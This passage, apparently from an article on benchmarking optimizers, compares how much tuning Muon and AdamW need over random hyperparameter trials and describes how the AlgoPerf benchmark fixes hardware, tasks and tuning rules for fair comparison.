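Akhtar and colleagues calculated how far the chosen configuration would fall short of the best of the 23. With a single random trial, the average shortfall was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. With five trials it was 1.7% and 0.4%, and with ten it was 0.7% and 0.1%. Muon needs a little more tuning, but most of the difference disappears after five trials. Both shortfalls must reach zero at 23 trials, so these results can't be used to predict what a longer search would find. That would require running more trials or assuming a formula, such as the power law that Lourie and colleagues derived for random search.

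These curves still depend on the search space. If most of the learning rates in method B's search range work poorly, its curve will rise slowly no matter how good the method is. The scores should also come from data that wasn't used to choose the configurations, because otherwise selection bias inflates the curve more as $k$ grows.

AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms introduced in 2023, sets the rules for comparison in advance. According to Akhtar and colleagues, it fixes the hardware, covers several tasks, measures the time needed to reach a target result and specifies how tuning is done. Inventors therefore can't give their own optimizer more trials than the baseline, and slow software counts against them. Wen and colleagues report that matrix-based optimizers also beat AdamW in the AlgoPerf competition, which is good evidence that their advantage doesn't come only from badly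 tuned baselines. Still, the ranking applies to one set of machines and one amount of tuning, and someone with ten times the budget might reasonably choose a different optimizer.
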